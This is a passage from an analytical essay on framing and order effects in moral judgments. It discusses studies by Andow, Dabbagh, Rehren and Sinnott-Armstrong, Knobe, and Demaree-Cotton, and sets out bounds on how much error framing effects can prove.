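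She shows that the two versions can differ in relevant information, but not that this difference explains the results. The trolley story already says that diverting the trolley will save the five, which leaves little room for doubts about competence. It is also unclear why the extra information would make philosophers more willing to approve of killing and other people less willing. Perhaps the two groups have different beliefs about themselves or give different weight to an agent's motives. Researchers could test this by telling participants that John has the same motives and abilities as they do and seeing whether the difference disappears.

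If Horvath and Wiegmann are right that the effect probably doesn't exist, there may be nothing to explain, but the dispute still affects how we interpret the evidence on framing as a whole. Of the 30 significant effects in Demaree-Cotton's survey, four come from experiments that changed who was acting, and these are among the larger ones. If she is right, these four may not be framing effects.

### Asking people what matters

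Researchers can ask people which features of a case are morally relevant instead of arguing about it. Andow asked participants whether they agreed that certain facts counted for or against an action. One statement was that the death of an innocent bystander counts against pushing him in front of the trolley. In some of Andow's experiments, nearly a third of participants disagreed with this statement, even though it might seem obvious.

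Dabbagh suspected that many of them had misunderstood the question. Someone who thinks that pushing the man is right might reject the statement because they take "counts against" to mean "is a decisive reason against". To prevent this, Dabbagh first asked participants what the agent should do, so that they could express their overall verdict separately. Dabbagh also revised the statements to specify that they were about one aspect of the action, "evaluated on its own". In an experiment with 427 people, average agreement with the statements was 70% in Andow's wording and 90% in the revised wording. In another, with 399 people, it rose from 66% to 87%. About the same share of participants correctly identified the shortest of three people after reading that Peter is taller than Alex and Alex is taller than Max.

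The clearer wording also removed an order effect. In Andow's wording, 91% of people who read the switch case first agreed that saving five lives counts in favor of diverting the trolley, compared with 62% of those who had already read about pushing the man. In the revised wording, the figures were 95% and 93%. Framing apparently affected how people understood the question, which accounted for some of its seeming effect on their judgments of relevance. Replacing "Abigail" with "you" made no significant difference in either wording.

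In these experiments, Dabbagh changed several things at once, including the instructions and the number of possible answers, so we can't tell which change raised agreement. The revised statement about the bystander also began by saying that his death is "a negative aspect" of pushing him. Dabbagh acknowledges that participants may have been agreeing with this vaguer claim, but he thinks they were unlikely to accept a statement if they agreed with only half of it.

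If the results hold up, most people agree that deaths count against an action and that saving lives counts in its favor. This agreement is of limited help in judging equivalence, because showing that two descriptions are equivalent requires ruling out every possible relevant difference, while a single one is enough to show that they are not. For example, people can agree that a death counts against both pushing the man and diverting the trolley, but disagree about whether pushing is worse for some further reason.

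### Frames that bring out real reasons

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argues in *Frame It Again* (2020) that some framing effects are rational even when people know that both descriptions refer to the same act. One of his main examples is the Greek king Agamemnon, whose fleet cannot sail for Troy unless he sacrifices his daughter Iphigenia to the goddess Artemis. Agamemnon would rather abandon the expedition than murder his daughter, but he would rather obey Artemis than abandon the expedition, even though he knows that obeying Artemis and murdering his daughter are the same act.

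According to Bermúdez, this need not be a mistake. Each description draws attention to something Agamemnon has reason to care about, his duties as a father in one and his duties to the goddess and the army in the other. A neutral description, such as "causing a girl's death so that ships can sail", would leave out both. People who face a hard decision may therefore understand it better if they look at it through several frames, even if doing so changes their preferences.

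Bermúdez's argument applies better to some moral frames than to others. "Killing the one" and "saving the five" draw attention to different reasons, both of them real. But "200 will be saved" and "400 will die" both concern how many people survive, so it is hard to see what a person could learn from one that they could not learn from the other.

Even in the trolley problem, Bermúdez's argument is a better defense of having conflicting reactions than of the verdicts people give in experiments. Agamemnon has both descriptions in mind and feels the force of each. Someone who reads only about killing the one, or only about saving the five, responds to a good reason but may give too little thought to the opposing reason. Two such readers may reach different verdicts only because of that neglect. Agamemnon still has to decide, and once he has considered both reasons, it would be strange for his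 decision to depend on which description he happened to think of last.

### The circularity of judging equivalence

To call a shift in judgment a framing effect, researchers must assume that the difference between the descriptions is morally irrelevant, which is itself a moral judgment. Demaree-Cotton acknowledges this. She considers it uncontroversial that case order and the wording of equivalent descriptions are irrelevant, but notes that people with other moral assumptions might count many more differences as mere frames. *Fallible but improvable* relies on a similar judgment, since it would have counted participants as inconsistent if they answered two paired cases differently because they thought the cases differed morally.

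The circularity is most awkward for people who use framing effects to argue that we should distrust moral intuitions in general. They need at least one moral claim, that the frame is irrelevant, to be more trustworthy than the intuitions they are criticizing. Sinnott-Armstrong could reply that if intuitionists themselves believe wording is irrelevant, he can use that belief against their position, whether or not he has independent grounds for it. This reply is fair for wording, but it doesn't work for the agent's identity, because Demaree-Cotton doesn't accept that the agent's identity is irrelevant.

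One way to depend less on any particular moral view is to treat two descriptions as equivalent only if the difference between them is irrelevant under every major moral theory. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes, see no moral difference between two complete descriptions of the same program, because the same people live and die. Someone who judges acts by duties or rights should also see no difference, since the description doesn't change how the program treats anyone. Nor does any major theory imply that diverting a trolley becomes worse because someone has just read about a different trolley case. The earlier case might remind the reader of a consideration they would otherwise have missed, but it doesn't change what happens in the later one.

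The theories disagree about many other pairs. For a consequentialist, pushing a man in front of the trolley is equivalent to diverting the trolley toward him if the results are the same. A defender of the doctrine of double effect denies this, because pushing uses the man's death as a means. The theories also disagree about taking someone's life preserver and declining to offer one's own, which many people consider morally different even when the outcome is the same. By this test, someone who judges the two cases in such a pair differently has not made an error. The pair "you" and "John" is an intermediate case. Most theories imply that the same rules apply to both, but some also make an agent's motives relevant, and readers may have different beliefs about the two agents' motives.

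Agreement between theories is therefore enough to identify the simplest frames, but it doesn't fully remove the circularity. The theories could all be wrong about the same thing, especially since philosophers developed them partly to fit widely shared intuitions. Almost everyone in some societies once agreed that a person's sex or caste was relevant to how others should treat them, but their agreement did not make it relevant. Agreement does, however, provide a premise that people on all sides of a dispute already accept.

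We can also show both descriptions to the person who gave the conflicting verdicts and ask whether the difference between the descriptions matters. If they say it doesn't but still judge the two differently, they are inconsistent by their own standard, and no outsider has to decide what is morally relevant. The test is less useful if they say it does matter, because they may be reporting a principle they have always held or one they just thought of to avoid changing their answer.

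## Why a framing effect is not random noise

Someone who gives different verdicts on two equivalent descriptions may not be responding to the difference in wording, because people also change their answers when they read exactly the same question twice. If framing effects were only this kind of random variation, they would be a minor problem, since researchers could remove them by asking more people and averaging the answers.

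### A model of moral ratings

A simple model splits a moral rating into three parts:

judgment = true value + frame shift + random error

The true value is the correct rating of the case, assuming there is one. The frame shift is the difference between the true value and the average rating that a particular wording or order produces. This shift includes any mistake people would make under every wording, such as a shared prejudice. Random error is everything else that makes individual answers differ, including disagreements between people and how each person feels that day. It averages to zero within each frame.

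In a hypothetical survey, respondents read about a doctor who diverts a scarce drug from one patient to five others, then rate how wrong this is from 1 (not at all wrong) to 7 (extremely wrong). There are two versions of the text. Both give all the facts, but one describes the doctor as letting a patient die and the other as saving five. Ratings average 6.0 in the "let die" version and 4.5 in the "save" version, with a standard deviation of 1.5 in each.

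The standard error indicates how far each average is likely to be from the average of an unlimited number of similar people. It is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of respondents. With a standard deviation of 1.5, the standard error is 0.3 for 25 people per version and 0.015 for 10,000. The larger survey almost eliminates random error, but the averages are still 1.5 points apart, so the extra respondents only make us more certain of the gap.

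We can't tell from the survey how much each version distorts people's ratings. The true value plus the "let die" shift must equal 6.0, and the true value plus the "save" shift must equal 4.5, which makes two equations with three unknowns. Subtracting one equation from the other shows that the shifts differ by 1.5, but the true value cancels out. We could raise the true value by any amount, lower both shifts by the same amount, and fit the data equally well. The table lists some of the possibilities.

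| True value | "Let die" shift | "Save" shift | Mean squared error, "let die" | Mean squared error, "save" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 0 | −1.5 | 2.25 | 4.50 |
| 5.25 | +0.75 | −0.75 | 2.81 | 2.81 |
| 4.5 | +1.5 | 0 | 4.50 | 2.25 |
| 3.0 | +3.0 | +1.5 | 11.25 | 4.50 |
| None | – | – | – | – |

The last two columns use the same formula for total error as the example of the 100-meter field, which Kahneman, quoted by Thought Economics, sums up as "bias-squared plus noise-squared". Each person's error is the bias of the group's average plus that person's distance from the average. Squaring this sum gives the squared bias, the squared distance, and twice the product of the two. Across the group, the distances average to zero, so the product also averages to zero, leaving the squared bias plus the average squared distance, which is the squared noise. In the table, the squared noise is always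 1.5², or 2.25, and the squared shift makes up the rest.

If the true value is 6.0, the "save" version doubles the squared error of a typical judgment, and if it is 4.5, the "let die" version does. If it is 3.0, both versions make people too harsh, and even the better one is off by 1.5 points. If there is no true value, there are no shifts or errors to calculate, but the two averages, the gap between them and the standard deviation stay the same.

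We can measure the scatter in judgments without knowing the true value, just as we can see how scattered shots are from the back of a target, where the bullseye isn't visible. In Nesterak's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, Kahneman says he had studied bias all his life before he came across insurance underwriters who judged the same thing and disagreed widely. If the underwriters all used the same form, a problem with its wording would shift all their judgments together, so measuring their disagreement would not reveal it.

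### When frames behave like noise

The best reason for calling framing effects noise is that people outside experiments encounter cases in many different wordings. Suppose each person in the drug survey had an equal chance of reading either version, and nobody recorded which one they read. The researchers would see a single set of ratings with an average of 5.25. The "let die" version would push ratings 0.75 above this average and the "save" version 0.75 below it. The variance (the square of the standard deviation) would therefore rise by 0.75², or about 0.56, from 2.25 to 2.81, and the standard deviation would rise from 1.5 to about 1.7.

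The researchers could not tell from the ratings that a fifth of the variance came from the wording, and a larger sample would reduce the wording's effect on the average, as it would for other sources of variance. Much of what we call noise may have causes like this. Tiredness, for instance, might make people harsher in a fairly predictable way, and we treat it as random only because it comes and goes and researchers don't usually measure it. A framing effect could therefore be ordinary noise with a known cause.

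This argument is right about the scatter, but the average depends on how many people read each version. If *p* is the share who read the "let die" version, the average rating is 4.5 + 1.5*p*. It is 5.25 if half of them read that version, 5.7 if 80% do and 4.8 if 20% do. A larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the average for a given mix. If a hospital allowed the practice only when the average was below 5, its decision would depend on whether fewer than a third of respondents had read the "let die" version.

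An even mix of the two frames gives the correct answer only if their shifts are equal and opposite, as in the second row of the table. The data give no reason to prefer that row. It is also unclear what counts as an even mix, because someone could always write a third version of the text, and an even mix of all three would usually have a different average. A rule for combining frames would need a justification other than the ratings.

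It also matters whether people see the same frame. If each of 10,000 people reads a randomly chosen version, the variance of their average is 2.81/10,000, which is negligible. If a single coin toss decides which version all 10,000 read, the variance is 0.56 + 2.25/10,000. Almost all of that comes from the coin toss, and adding people would not reduce the coin toss's share. Many real decisions are like the second case. In a referendum, for example, every voter reads the same question, so the wording moves the whole electorate in one direction.

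Whether frames count as noise depends partly on what we are judging. In a court system where officials describe similar crimes differently, frames would add to the unwanted variability that Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein criticize, and defendants could fairly complain. But when people judge a single case that they have all read in the same words, the frame acts as a bias of unknown size.

People can also choose a frame on purpose. A campaigner cannot make the public's random errors favor her side, but she can choose whether her leaflet describes the lives saved or the lives lost, and predict which way the average judgment will move.

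### How often answers change without a change of frame

Random error is still a problem when measuring framing effects in individuals, because a person who answers differently under two frames might have changed their answer even if the frame had stayed the same. Rehren's *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* summarizes an experiment that he and Sinnott-Armstrong published in 2022. They asked 288 people to judge six dilemmas in which someone could sacrifice one person to save five, on a scale from 1 (the agent definitely should do it) to 7 (definitely should not). About a week later, the same people judged the same dilemmas in the same order, with only the characters' names changed so that participants would be less likely to remember the stories.

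The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.66, where 1 would mean the ratings kept exactly the same pattern. Participants changed 49% of their ratings, by an average of 1.9 points. In 14% of cases, the new rating crossed the midpoint, reversing the participant's verdict on whether the agent should act. In another 11%, the rating moved onto or off the midpoint. Over half of the participants reversed at least one of their six verdicts.

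Few of these changes seem to have come from further thought. Someone who changes their mind for a good reason should usually keep the new verdict. But when 241 participants judged the dilemmas a third time, those who had already revised a verdict were more likely than others to change it this time. Only 16% of participants said that thinking about or discussing the dilemmas had changed their mind about any of them, and they made less than a fifth of the revisions. People don't always know why their opinions have changed, so these self-reports are only rough evidence.

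If nobody's views changed permanently during the week, the correlation of 0.66 also means that about two-thirds of the variance in ratings, which the model treats as random error, came from lasting disagreements between people, and about one-third from fluctuations within each person. A larger sample averages out both, but only the fluctuations can make one person give two different answers.

Experiments that show both frames to the same people often take place in a single session, where answers may fluctuate less than they do over a week. Surdina and Sanborn (2017), in *Temporal variability in moral value judgement*, had psychology students complete a questionnaire about their moral values six times in under half an hour. The students answered with a slider, so they could not repeat a number they remembered. Each student's answers varied from one round to the next, but less than answers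 varied between students.

Surdina and Sanborn also looked for a pattern in these small changes. The model that fit best had two separate sources of fluctuation, one affecting answers about harm and fairness and the other answers about loyalty, authority and purity. They took this as evidence that the students' values varied from moment to moment, since imprecise use of the slider should have affected all the answers in the same way. The analysis included only 66 students, almost all young women, so the pattern needs confirmation. But if Surdina and Sanborn are right, some of the model's random error is real variation in what people value.

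### Why flip rates need a baseline

A flip rate is the share of people, or of cases, whose verdict changes when only the frame changes. In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's experiment, 14% of verdicts reversed without any change of frame, so a flip rate of 14% in a similar framing experiment might have nothing to do with framing.

Suppose 1,000 people judge a case in one frame and then, a week later, in another. Of these, 200 change their verdict, 130 from "permissible" to "wrong" and 70 the other way. Now suppose another 1,000 people judge the same version twice, and 140 change their verdict, 70 in each direction. Most of the changes in the first group would then probably have happened without the change of frame, so the 20% flip rate would overstate the framing effect.

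There are two ways to correct for this. The first is to subtract the flips in one direction from those in the other, which leaves a net movement of 60 people, or 6 percentage points. Comparing two separate groups that each saw one frame should give about the same result. But the net movement misses people whom the frame pushed in the less common direction. The second way is to subtract the baseline of 140 flips from the total of 200, which requires a control group that sees the same frame twice with the same delay in between. This also gives 60, so there is no sign that the frame pushed people in both directions. If the second figure had been much larger than the first, the frame would probably have been moving different people in different directions.

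Without such a baseline, some published figures are hard to interpret. In *Fallible but improvable*, for example, inconsistent answers differed by an average of 34% of the scale's length. When ratings of identical dilemmas changed after a week, they moved by an average of 32% of the scale's length. Answers were inconsistent in 62% of pairs, and 49% of ratings changed after a week, but the two experiments used different cases and delays, so we can't attribute the 13-point difference to framing. Still, many of the inconsistencies in *Fallible but improvable* may have been ordinary fluctuations.

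### Schelling's tax question

So far, the true value in the model has been the right answer to a moral question. Someone who doubts that there are right answers could instead treat the true value as a person's own settled opinion, and say that frames distort it. Kahneman came to believe that people sometimes don't have a settled opinion either. His argument in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* draws on a story about the economist Thomas Schelling, which Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Helping the Poor Is Not Intuitive* retells.

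Schelling was teaching a class at Harvard's Kennedy School about how the tax code treats children. He explained that the standard exemption for each child is the same whatever the family's income, then asked whether it should be larger for the rich than for the poor. Almost all the students said it should not.

Schelling then pointed out that the tax code's starting point, a family without children, is arbitrary. It could instead start from a family with two children and add a surcharge for families with fewer. He asked whether the childless poor should pay as large a surcharge as the childless rich. The students again said no, because they thought the rich should pay more.

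These answers contradict each other because the exemption and the surcharge are the same sum. Both are the difference between a family's tax without children and its tax with them. Suppose a rich couple pays $40,000 in tax without children and $37,000 with two, while a poor couple pays $4,000 without children and $2,000 with two. The students would call this policy unfair if it were described as an exemption, because it gives rich parents $3,000 and poor parents only $2,000. They would support it if it were described as a surcharge, because it charges the childless rich an extra $3,000 and the childless poor an extra $2,000.

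No other numbers would satisfy them either, because their first answer requires the difference to be no larger for rich families than for poor families, and their second requires it to be larger. Online experiments about tax policy have since found the same pair of preferences.

The two descriptions may not be morally equivalent. FREE Policy Briefs, which presents the example as a child benefit and a fee for childlessness, notes that the fee would treat having no children as socially undesirable. A benefit may well not express that disapproval. This difference might be a reason to prefer one system, but it doesn't explain why the amount should vary with income in opposite ways under the two.

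Kahneman argues that people have an immediate answer to any question about the rich and the poor, which is to favor the poor, and that this rule gives contradictory results when the frame changes. He concludes that in this case "there is no underlying preference that is masked or distorted by the frame", and he makes the same claim about the disease problem and the choice between surgery and radiation. He writes that our moral intuitions are "about descriptions, not about substance". If he is right, the model should not include a term for a settled opinion that the frame shifts. A person has only an answer to each version of the question, plus some random error.

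Kahneman seems to be right about the question Schelling asked, but his conclusion is too strong if it means that the students had no stable values. In both frames, they wanted poor families to pay less. They could have achieved this without contradiction by cutting taxes for all poor families, whether or not they had children. But they had no opinion about how the tax difference between parents and non-parents should vary with income, and few people have ever had reason to form one. Their concern for the poor wasn't specific enough to settle that question.

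### Distorted judgments and contradictory intuitions

In other cases, a frame seems instead to distort what people really think. In Tversky and Kahneman's problem about gambling for money, people presumably preferred more money to less all along, and splitting the decision in two kept them from seeing how to get it. A moral judgment could be similar. Someone's true judgment would be the one they would reach after considering every relevant description of a case. This requires an opinion stable enough for the person to return to, but it doesn't require moral facts.

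It is less clear that people have such opinions about hard cases. If they did, thinking about other descriptions of a case should help them find those opinions, but it did not reduce order effects in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment. However, the experiment's 15-second wait may have been too short for people to think through an unfamiliar problem.

Joshua Knobe proposes a third account, in which people have several stable intuitions that contradict one another. *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real* (Knobe, 2025) begins with the history of research on priming, the idea that small features of a situation can change how people think. Psychologists once reported, for example, that sitting at a dirty desk greatly changed people's moral judgments. Many researchers saw framing effects as further evidence that judgments are easily changed. But most attempts to replicate the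 priming studies in social psychology failed, while framing effects have replicated well. Knobe concludes that framing needs a different explanation that doesn't treat people's judgments as unstable.

Knobe describes having three intuitions about the disease problem. The sure program seems correct when the programs are described in terms of lives saved, and the gamble seems correct when they are described in terms of deaths. It also seems to him that the correct answer can't depend on the description. At least one of these intuitions must be false, yet he has all three at once, and noticing the contradiction doesn't make any of them go away. He compares this to a visual illusion that people still see after learning it is an illusion. Framing effects might then be an extreme case of stability in intuitions.

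Knobe (2021), in *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable Across Both Demographic Groups and Situations*, distinguishes inconsistency from instability. People are unstable if their intuition about the same question changes from one occasion to another. They are inconsistent if their intuitions about different questions can't all be true, even if none of them ever changes. Many people, for example, think that a drunk driver who kills someone deserves far more blame than one who gets home safely, but also that luck can't affect how much blame a person deserves, and they may hold both beliefs all their lives.

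One person can also have conflicting intuitions about a single question. Knobe (2026), in *Conflicting Intuitions*, gives the example of a town that bans making music at home after midnight to stop loud parties. A woman comes home late and sings to herself almost inaudibly. She has broken the rule as written but done nothing it was meant to prevent, and Knobe feels drawn to saying both that she violated it and that she didn't. When people have to pick one answer in cases like this, they split into two groups. Knobe argues that both groups probably have both intuitions and differ only in which one they choose to report.

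Several experiments support this. Flanagan and colleagues gave people four cases in which a rule's text conflicted with its purpose, and most participants followed the text in some cases and the purpose in others. Dranseika asked about a ship whose owner had replaced every plank, and about a second ship built from the old planks. Given the option, most people said it made sense to call either ship the original. Deery and colleagues had people rate statements expressing opposite views of free will, and most agreed with both sides. This last result could partly reflect a habit of agreeing with survey statements, since people who agreed more with one side also tended to agree more with the other.

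Knobe describes the overall evidence as moderate, and none of these experiments varied the wording of a case to produce a framing effect. But the experiments do suggest how an order effect could work. A person who reads about diverting a trolley may feel both that saving five people is right and that killing one is wrong. A case they read just before this one might then affect which intuition they report without changing either.

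One result about stability over time fits the idea that people have two intuitions and report a different one each time. When participants in Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's experiment reversed a verdict, their rating moved by an average of 3.6 points on the seven-point scale. A reversal could be as small as two points, from 3 to 5, so people often seem to have given a fairly definite answer in the first week and the opposite answer in the second. But people who clicked at random would also produce large reversals, of about 4 points on average. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong removed participants who failed an attention check, which makes carelessness a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out.

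### Evidence that would separate the accounts

Asking people the same question in the same frame many times would help to distinguish framing from noise, but it wouldn't show which of these accounts is correct, because they all predict that each wording will keep producing its usual answer. In a more informative experiment, researchers would randomly assign people to one version of a case, then show them both versions together and let them take as long as they liked to reach a final verdict. The researchers would also ask them how right each option still seemed in each version.

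If frames distort an underlying judgment, people who have read both versions should reach the same verdict regardless of which they read first. In the drug survey, the groups that started at 6.0 and 4.5 might both end at 4.7 after reading both. Researchers could then use 4.7 as a baseline and estimate that the "let die" version raised ratings by 1.3 points and the "save" version lowered them by 0.2. This would not show that 4.7 was the morally correct rating. Showing the versions together is also a way of presenting the case, so the researchers would need to check that people reached the same verdict with a different layout and after a delay.

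If Kahneman is right, people's final verdicts should still depend on arbitrary details, such as which version came first or which was at the top of the page. Greater consistency alone would not show that he is wrong. People became more consistent in *Fallible but improvable* when they saw two cases side by side, but each group could have done so by applying its first verdict to both versions, which would leave the groups as far apart as before.

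Knobe's account predicts that each wording will keep prompting the same intuition even after people have decided. Someone who has settled on the sure program in the disease problem should still feel that the gamble is right whenever they reread the version about deaths. A study that asked people only for their verdict would miss this, because people can reject an intuition they still have.

Kahneman could accept this result, since he also denies that there is one underlying judgment. The remaining disagreement is about what happens while someone reads a single version. In a reply to a comment on his post, Knobe asks whether a frame temporarily puts people into one way of thinking, so that they can't see the case from the other perspective, or whether they can feel the tension between the two perspectives in the same moment. His account requires that they can feel this tension. Researchers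 could test this by asking people who have just read about both versions to rate all three of Knobe's intuitions at once, including the intuition that the correct answer must be the same for both. If most people strongly endorsed all three, it would be hard to argue that each frame had replaced one way of thinking with another.

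## How much error a framing effect proves, with and without moral facts

Even if we knew exactly how a frame changes a verdict, we would still have to decide how much the change should worry us. Some philosophers think framing effects show that people can't trust a moral judgment merely because it seems true to them. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong gave the best-known argument for this in 2008. Much of the debate since then has been about how many moral judgments would have been different in another frame, and how many of them must be wrong.

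### Sinnott-Armstrong's argument

Sinnott-Armstrong's target is moral intuitionism. As Demaree-Cotton sets it out, his argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. If people form moral intuitions in circumstances where those intuitions are unreliable, and they ought to know this, the intuitions need support from other beliefs to be justified.
2. Moral intuitions are unreliable in any circumstances where they are subject to framing effects.
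3. There are many such circumstances.
4. People ought to know that there are.
5. Moral intuitions in those circumstances therefore need support from other beliefs.

Intuitionists disagree about what justifies an intuition. Some think an intuition is justified if it seems true and nothing counts against it. Robert Audi requires a certain kind of reflection, and Russ Shafer-Landau requires that a reliable process produced the intuition. The argument is a problem for all of these views, because evidence that an intuition is unreliable is a reason to doubt it, whatever its justification.

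The argument is attractive partly because it doesn't require knowing which moral judgments are true. To show that a process leads people away from the moral truth, critics usually have to rely on other moral judgments, whose reliability can also be questioned. Yeo, in *Defusing the Regress Challenge to Debunking Arguments*, describes this as a regress that some philosophers think can't be stopped. Sinnott-Armstrong needs only the judgment that the difference between the frames is irrelevant. If a process produces contrary verdicts on equivalent cases, and they can't both be correct, it has gone wrong at least once. McDonald and colleagues point out that this is true even if we can't say where the error is.

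Sinnott-Armstrong also extends the argument from the cases in the experiments to moral intuitions in general. He thinks people who know the evidence should assign a large probability of error to any moral intuition until they have a special reason to put it in a safer class (quoted in *Framing Effects*, a set of lecture notes on moral psychology). Similarly, a shopper who hears that many jars from a factory are contaminated would avoid all of the factory's jars until someone had tested them.

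Sinnott-Armstrong leaves open that some moral beliefs are justified, since people may be able to support their intuitions with other beliefs. Kumar and May (2019), in *How to Debunk Moral Beliefs*, doubt that he can avoid the broader conclusion that all moral beliefs are unjustified. He says himself that everyday moral reasoning can't begin without intuitions, so it is unclear where the independent support would come from. Hebert (2013), in *Sinnott-Armstrong on intuitionism*, argues that even someone who accepts Sinnott-Armstrong's argument need not become a moral skeptic, and that the three studies he cites don't show every moral intuition to be unreliable.

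### How many people would change their answer

Demaree-Cotton accepts the first premise but thinks the second is too strong. People sometimes misperceive things, yet most of their beliefs based on sight are justified. By the same standard, a framing effect should undermine a moral judgment only if the frame is likely enough to have determined it. She says a frame determines a person's judgment if changing only the frame would have led them to make an incompatible one.

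Sinnott-Armstrong did not say exactly how much error is too much, but he suggested that a belief is unjustified if it is reasonable to give it a 45% chance of being false. Demaree-Cotton objected that he never estimated how likely moral intuitions are to depend on the frame, so she tried to estimate it herself.

One of her examples is Haidt and Baron's experiment on order effects, in which a man lies to the buyer of his car, who is a stranger in one story and a friend in the other. When the story about the stranger came first, 88% of participants rated lying to the friend as worse, compared with 66% when the story about the friend came first.

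Haidt and Baron made three similar comparisons, two of them about whether harmful acts are worse than harmful omissions. In one of these, 80% judged the act worse when the omission came first, but 50% did when the act came first.

Demaree-Cotton subtracts 66 from 88 and concludes that there is a 22% chance that the order determined a participant's answer, and a 78% chance that the participant would have answered the same way in either order. She applied this method to 30 statistically significant effects and found that, on average, about 80% of judgments would have stayed the same if the frame had changed. She is inclined to think this is reliable enough for an intuition to be justified unless something else counts against it, though she says she has no strong view about the threshold.

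As with the Loop experiment, subtracting gives the correct flip rate only if nobody moves against the trend. We can sort people into four groups by what they would say in each order. The table shows the two most extreme splits that fit Haidt and Baron's results.

| What people would say about lying to a friend | Fewest flips | Most flips |
|---|---|---|
| Worse, in both orders | 66% | 54% |
| Worse only if the stranger comes first | 22% | 34% |
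| Worse only if the friend comes first | 0% | 12% |
| Not worse, in both orders | 12% | 0% |
| **Total who would flip** | **22%** | **46%** |

In both columns, 88% say "worse" when the stranger comes first and 66% when the friend does, so we can't tell from the experiment which column is closer to the truth. Everyone who flips says "not worse" in exactly one of the two orders. Since 12% say this when the stranger comes first and 34% when the friend does, the flip rate can't exceed the sum, 46%.

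More generally, if a share *p*₁ of people give a certain verdict in one frame and a share *p*₂ give it in the other, the flip rate is at least |*p*₁ − *p*₂| and at most the smaller of *p*₁ + *p*₂ and 2 − *p*₁ − *p*₂. Demaree-Cotton's method always gives the lowest possible flip rate. If we apply both formulas to all 30 of her effects, the average share of judgments that would stay the same if the frame changed is between about 31% and 80%.

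The lower end of this range is unlikely, since it would require people to change their verdicts in opposite directions as often as the totals allow. But some people will normally change against the trend, because people sometimes reverse a verdict even when the frame stays the same. The true figure for Demaree-Cotton's studies is therefore probably below 80%, but these experiments don't show how far below.

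McDonald and colleagues, including Sinnott-Armstrong, make the related criticism that a difference between two groups is not the probability that a frame determined a randomly chosen person's judgment. They add that such an average hides differences between people and between kinds of intuition. They conclude that moral intuitions are less reliable than Demaree-Cotton suggests, but their meta-analysis isn't directly comparable with her survey because they studied valence framing, whereas all 30 of her effects come from changes in the order of cases or in who was acting.

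Her average also leaves out 12 comparisons with no significant effect. If we include them and take their small differences at face value, the average share of judgments that survive rises from 80% to about 84%. This is still an upper limit, because it again assumes that nobody moved against the trend.

An average can also mislead someone who knows which frame they saw. Suppose the order changes as few people's answers as possible in the car story. Among those who started with the stranger and said "worse", 22 out of every 88 (25%) would have answered differently in the other order. Among those who started with the friend and said "not worse", 22 out of every 34 (65%) would have. Demaree-Cotton acknowledges that the risk varies, but thinks the average is the right figure for everyday life, where people rarely know that a frame is affecting them. Someone who has read about the experiment and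 remembers which story came first can't defend relying on the average this way.

### How many answers must be wrong

If the question has a right answer, someone who would say "worse" in one order and "not worse" in the other is wrong in only one of them. When equal numbers of people read each order, about half of those who would flip will have read the order in which they are wrong. The error rate is therefore at least half the flip rate, so with a flip rate of 22%, at least 11% of all the answers are wrong.

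If one answer is right for everybody, the minimum share of wrong answers is higher, at 23%. If lying to a friend really is worse, 12% of one group and 34% of the other were wrong, an average of 23%. If it isn't worse, 88% and 66% were wrong, an average of 77%.

But we could reach this figure without a framing effect. If 77% of people had said "worse" in both orders, order would have had no effect, yet at least 23% would still have been wrong, because people who disagree about a question with one right answer can't all be correct. In the column of the table with the fewest flips, the 23% consists of 11% from people who would flip and 12% from people who would say "not worse" in both orders. If moral truth is relative to each judge, those 12% may be right by their own standards, leaving only the 11% as error.

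These two figures are the same if the flip rate is at its maximum, because nobody would then say "not worse" in both orders, and half of the 46% who flip is 23%. The 11% is a minimum that assumes everyone who flips moves in the same direction.

If there is no moral truth of any kind, the experiment doesn't show that any of the answers are wrong. The same results can therefore prove an error rate of at least 23% or at least 11%, or fail to prove any error, depending on what we assume about moral truth.

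The 11% also depends on equal numbers of people reading each order. If everybody had started with the stranger, all those who would have flipped might have been right, and the order effect would show only that they would have been wrong in the other order. The same applies to a referendum in which all the voters read the same question. If a different wording would have reversed the result, then one of the two wordings would produce a wrong result, but not necessarily the one the voters read.

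Andow (2016) points out in *Reliable but not home free?* that framing effects can't show that people are wrong more than half the time on a question with two possible answers. Someone who flips is right in one frame and wrong in the other, so even if everyone flipped, half of the answers would be right. To establish an error rate of 45% from framing alone, Sinnott-Armstrong would need a flip rate of 90%. The largest difference in Demaree-Cotton's survey is 40 percentage points.

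This seems to help Demaree-Cotton, since a flip rate of 20% proves an error rate of only 10%. But Andow notes that Demaree-Cotton sometimes treats her 80%, the share of judgments that would survive a change of frame, as a measure of reliability, although people can be consistently wrong. If the other 20% are right half the time, the framing effect shows that at least 10% of all the judgments are wrong, but as many as 90% could be.

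### Whether a small effect matters

Philosophers were already debating framing effects before Sinnott-Armstrong published his argument. In 1998 Tamara Horowitz argued that they undermine moral intuitions, and Frances Kamm and Mark van Roojen soon argued that they don't. In reply to Sinnott-Armstrong, Shafer-Landau insisted that no change of wording would alter his own belief about torturing a child. If he is right, the error rate for trolley problems doesn't apply to every moral belief. Demaree-Cotton compares this to vision, which is unreliable for very distant objects but not in general.

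Sinnott-Armstrong can accept that the belief about torture is in a safer class. He would add that people need a reason to put it there, and he takes this to mean that the belief depends on other beliefs. Demaree-Cotton thinks this confuses supporting a belief with answering an objection to it. Suppose a colleague warns you that your thermometer might be broken, and you check that it isn't. You now have a reason to trust the thermometer, but your belief that it is 20 degrees outside still comes from reading it. In the same way, learning that framing effects are weak only removes a reason to doubt the intuition people already had that torture is wrong, without giving them a new reason to think so.

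This reply is a convincing defense of intuitionism, but people still have to check a moral intuition when they have grounds to suspect it, as they would a thermometer. Beliefs about torture are easy to check, but it is much harder to check a judgment about a trolley or a scarce drug, where experiments have found large framing effects.

Kumar and May argue that framing effects are too weak to undermine moral beliefs in general. They think evidence of a bad influence should lead people to abandon a belief only if the influence is the main basis for it. In most of the studies Sinnott-Armstrong cites, changing the frame either had no effect or left the average answer on the same side of the scale. Intentions and outcomes have much larger effects on moral judgments, and both seem morally relevant. Kumar and May know of no experiment in which wording or order stopped people from condemning someone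 who deliberately poisoned an innocent co-worker. They conclude that framing may reverse a limited set of beliefs, mainly unconfident judgments about difficult dilemmas.

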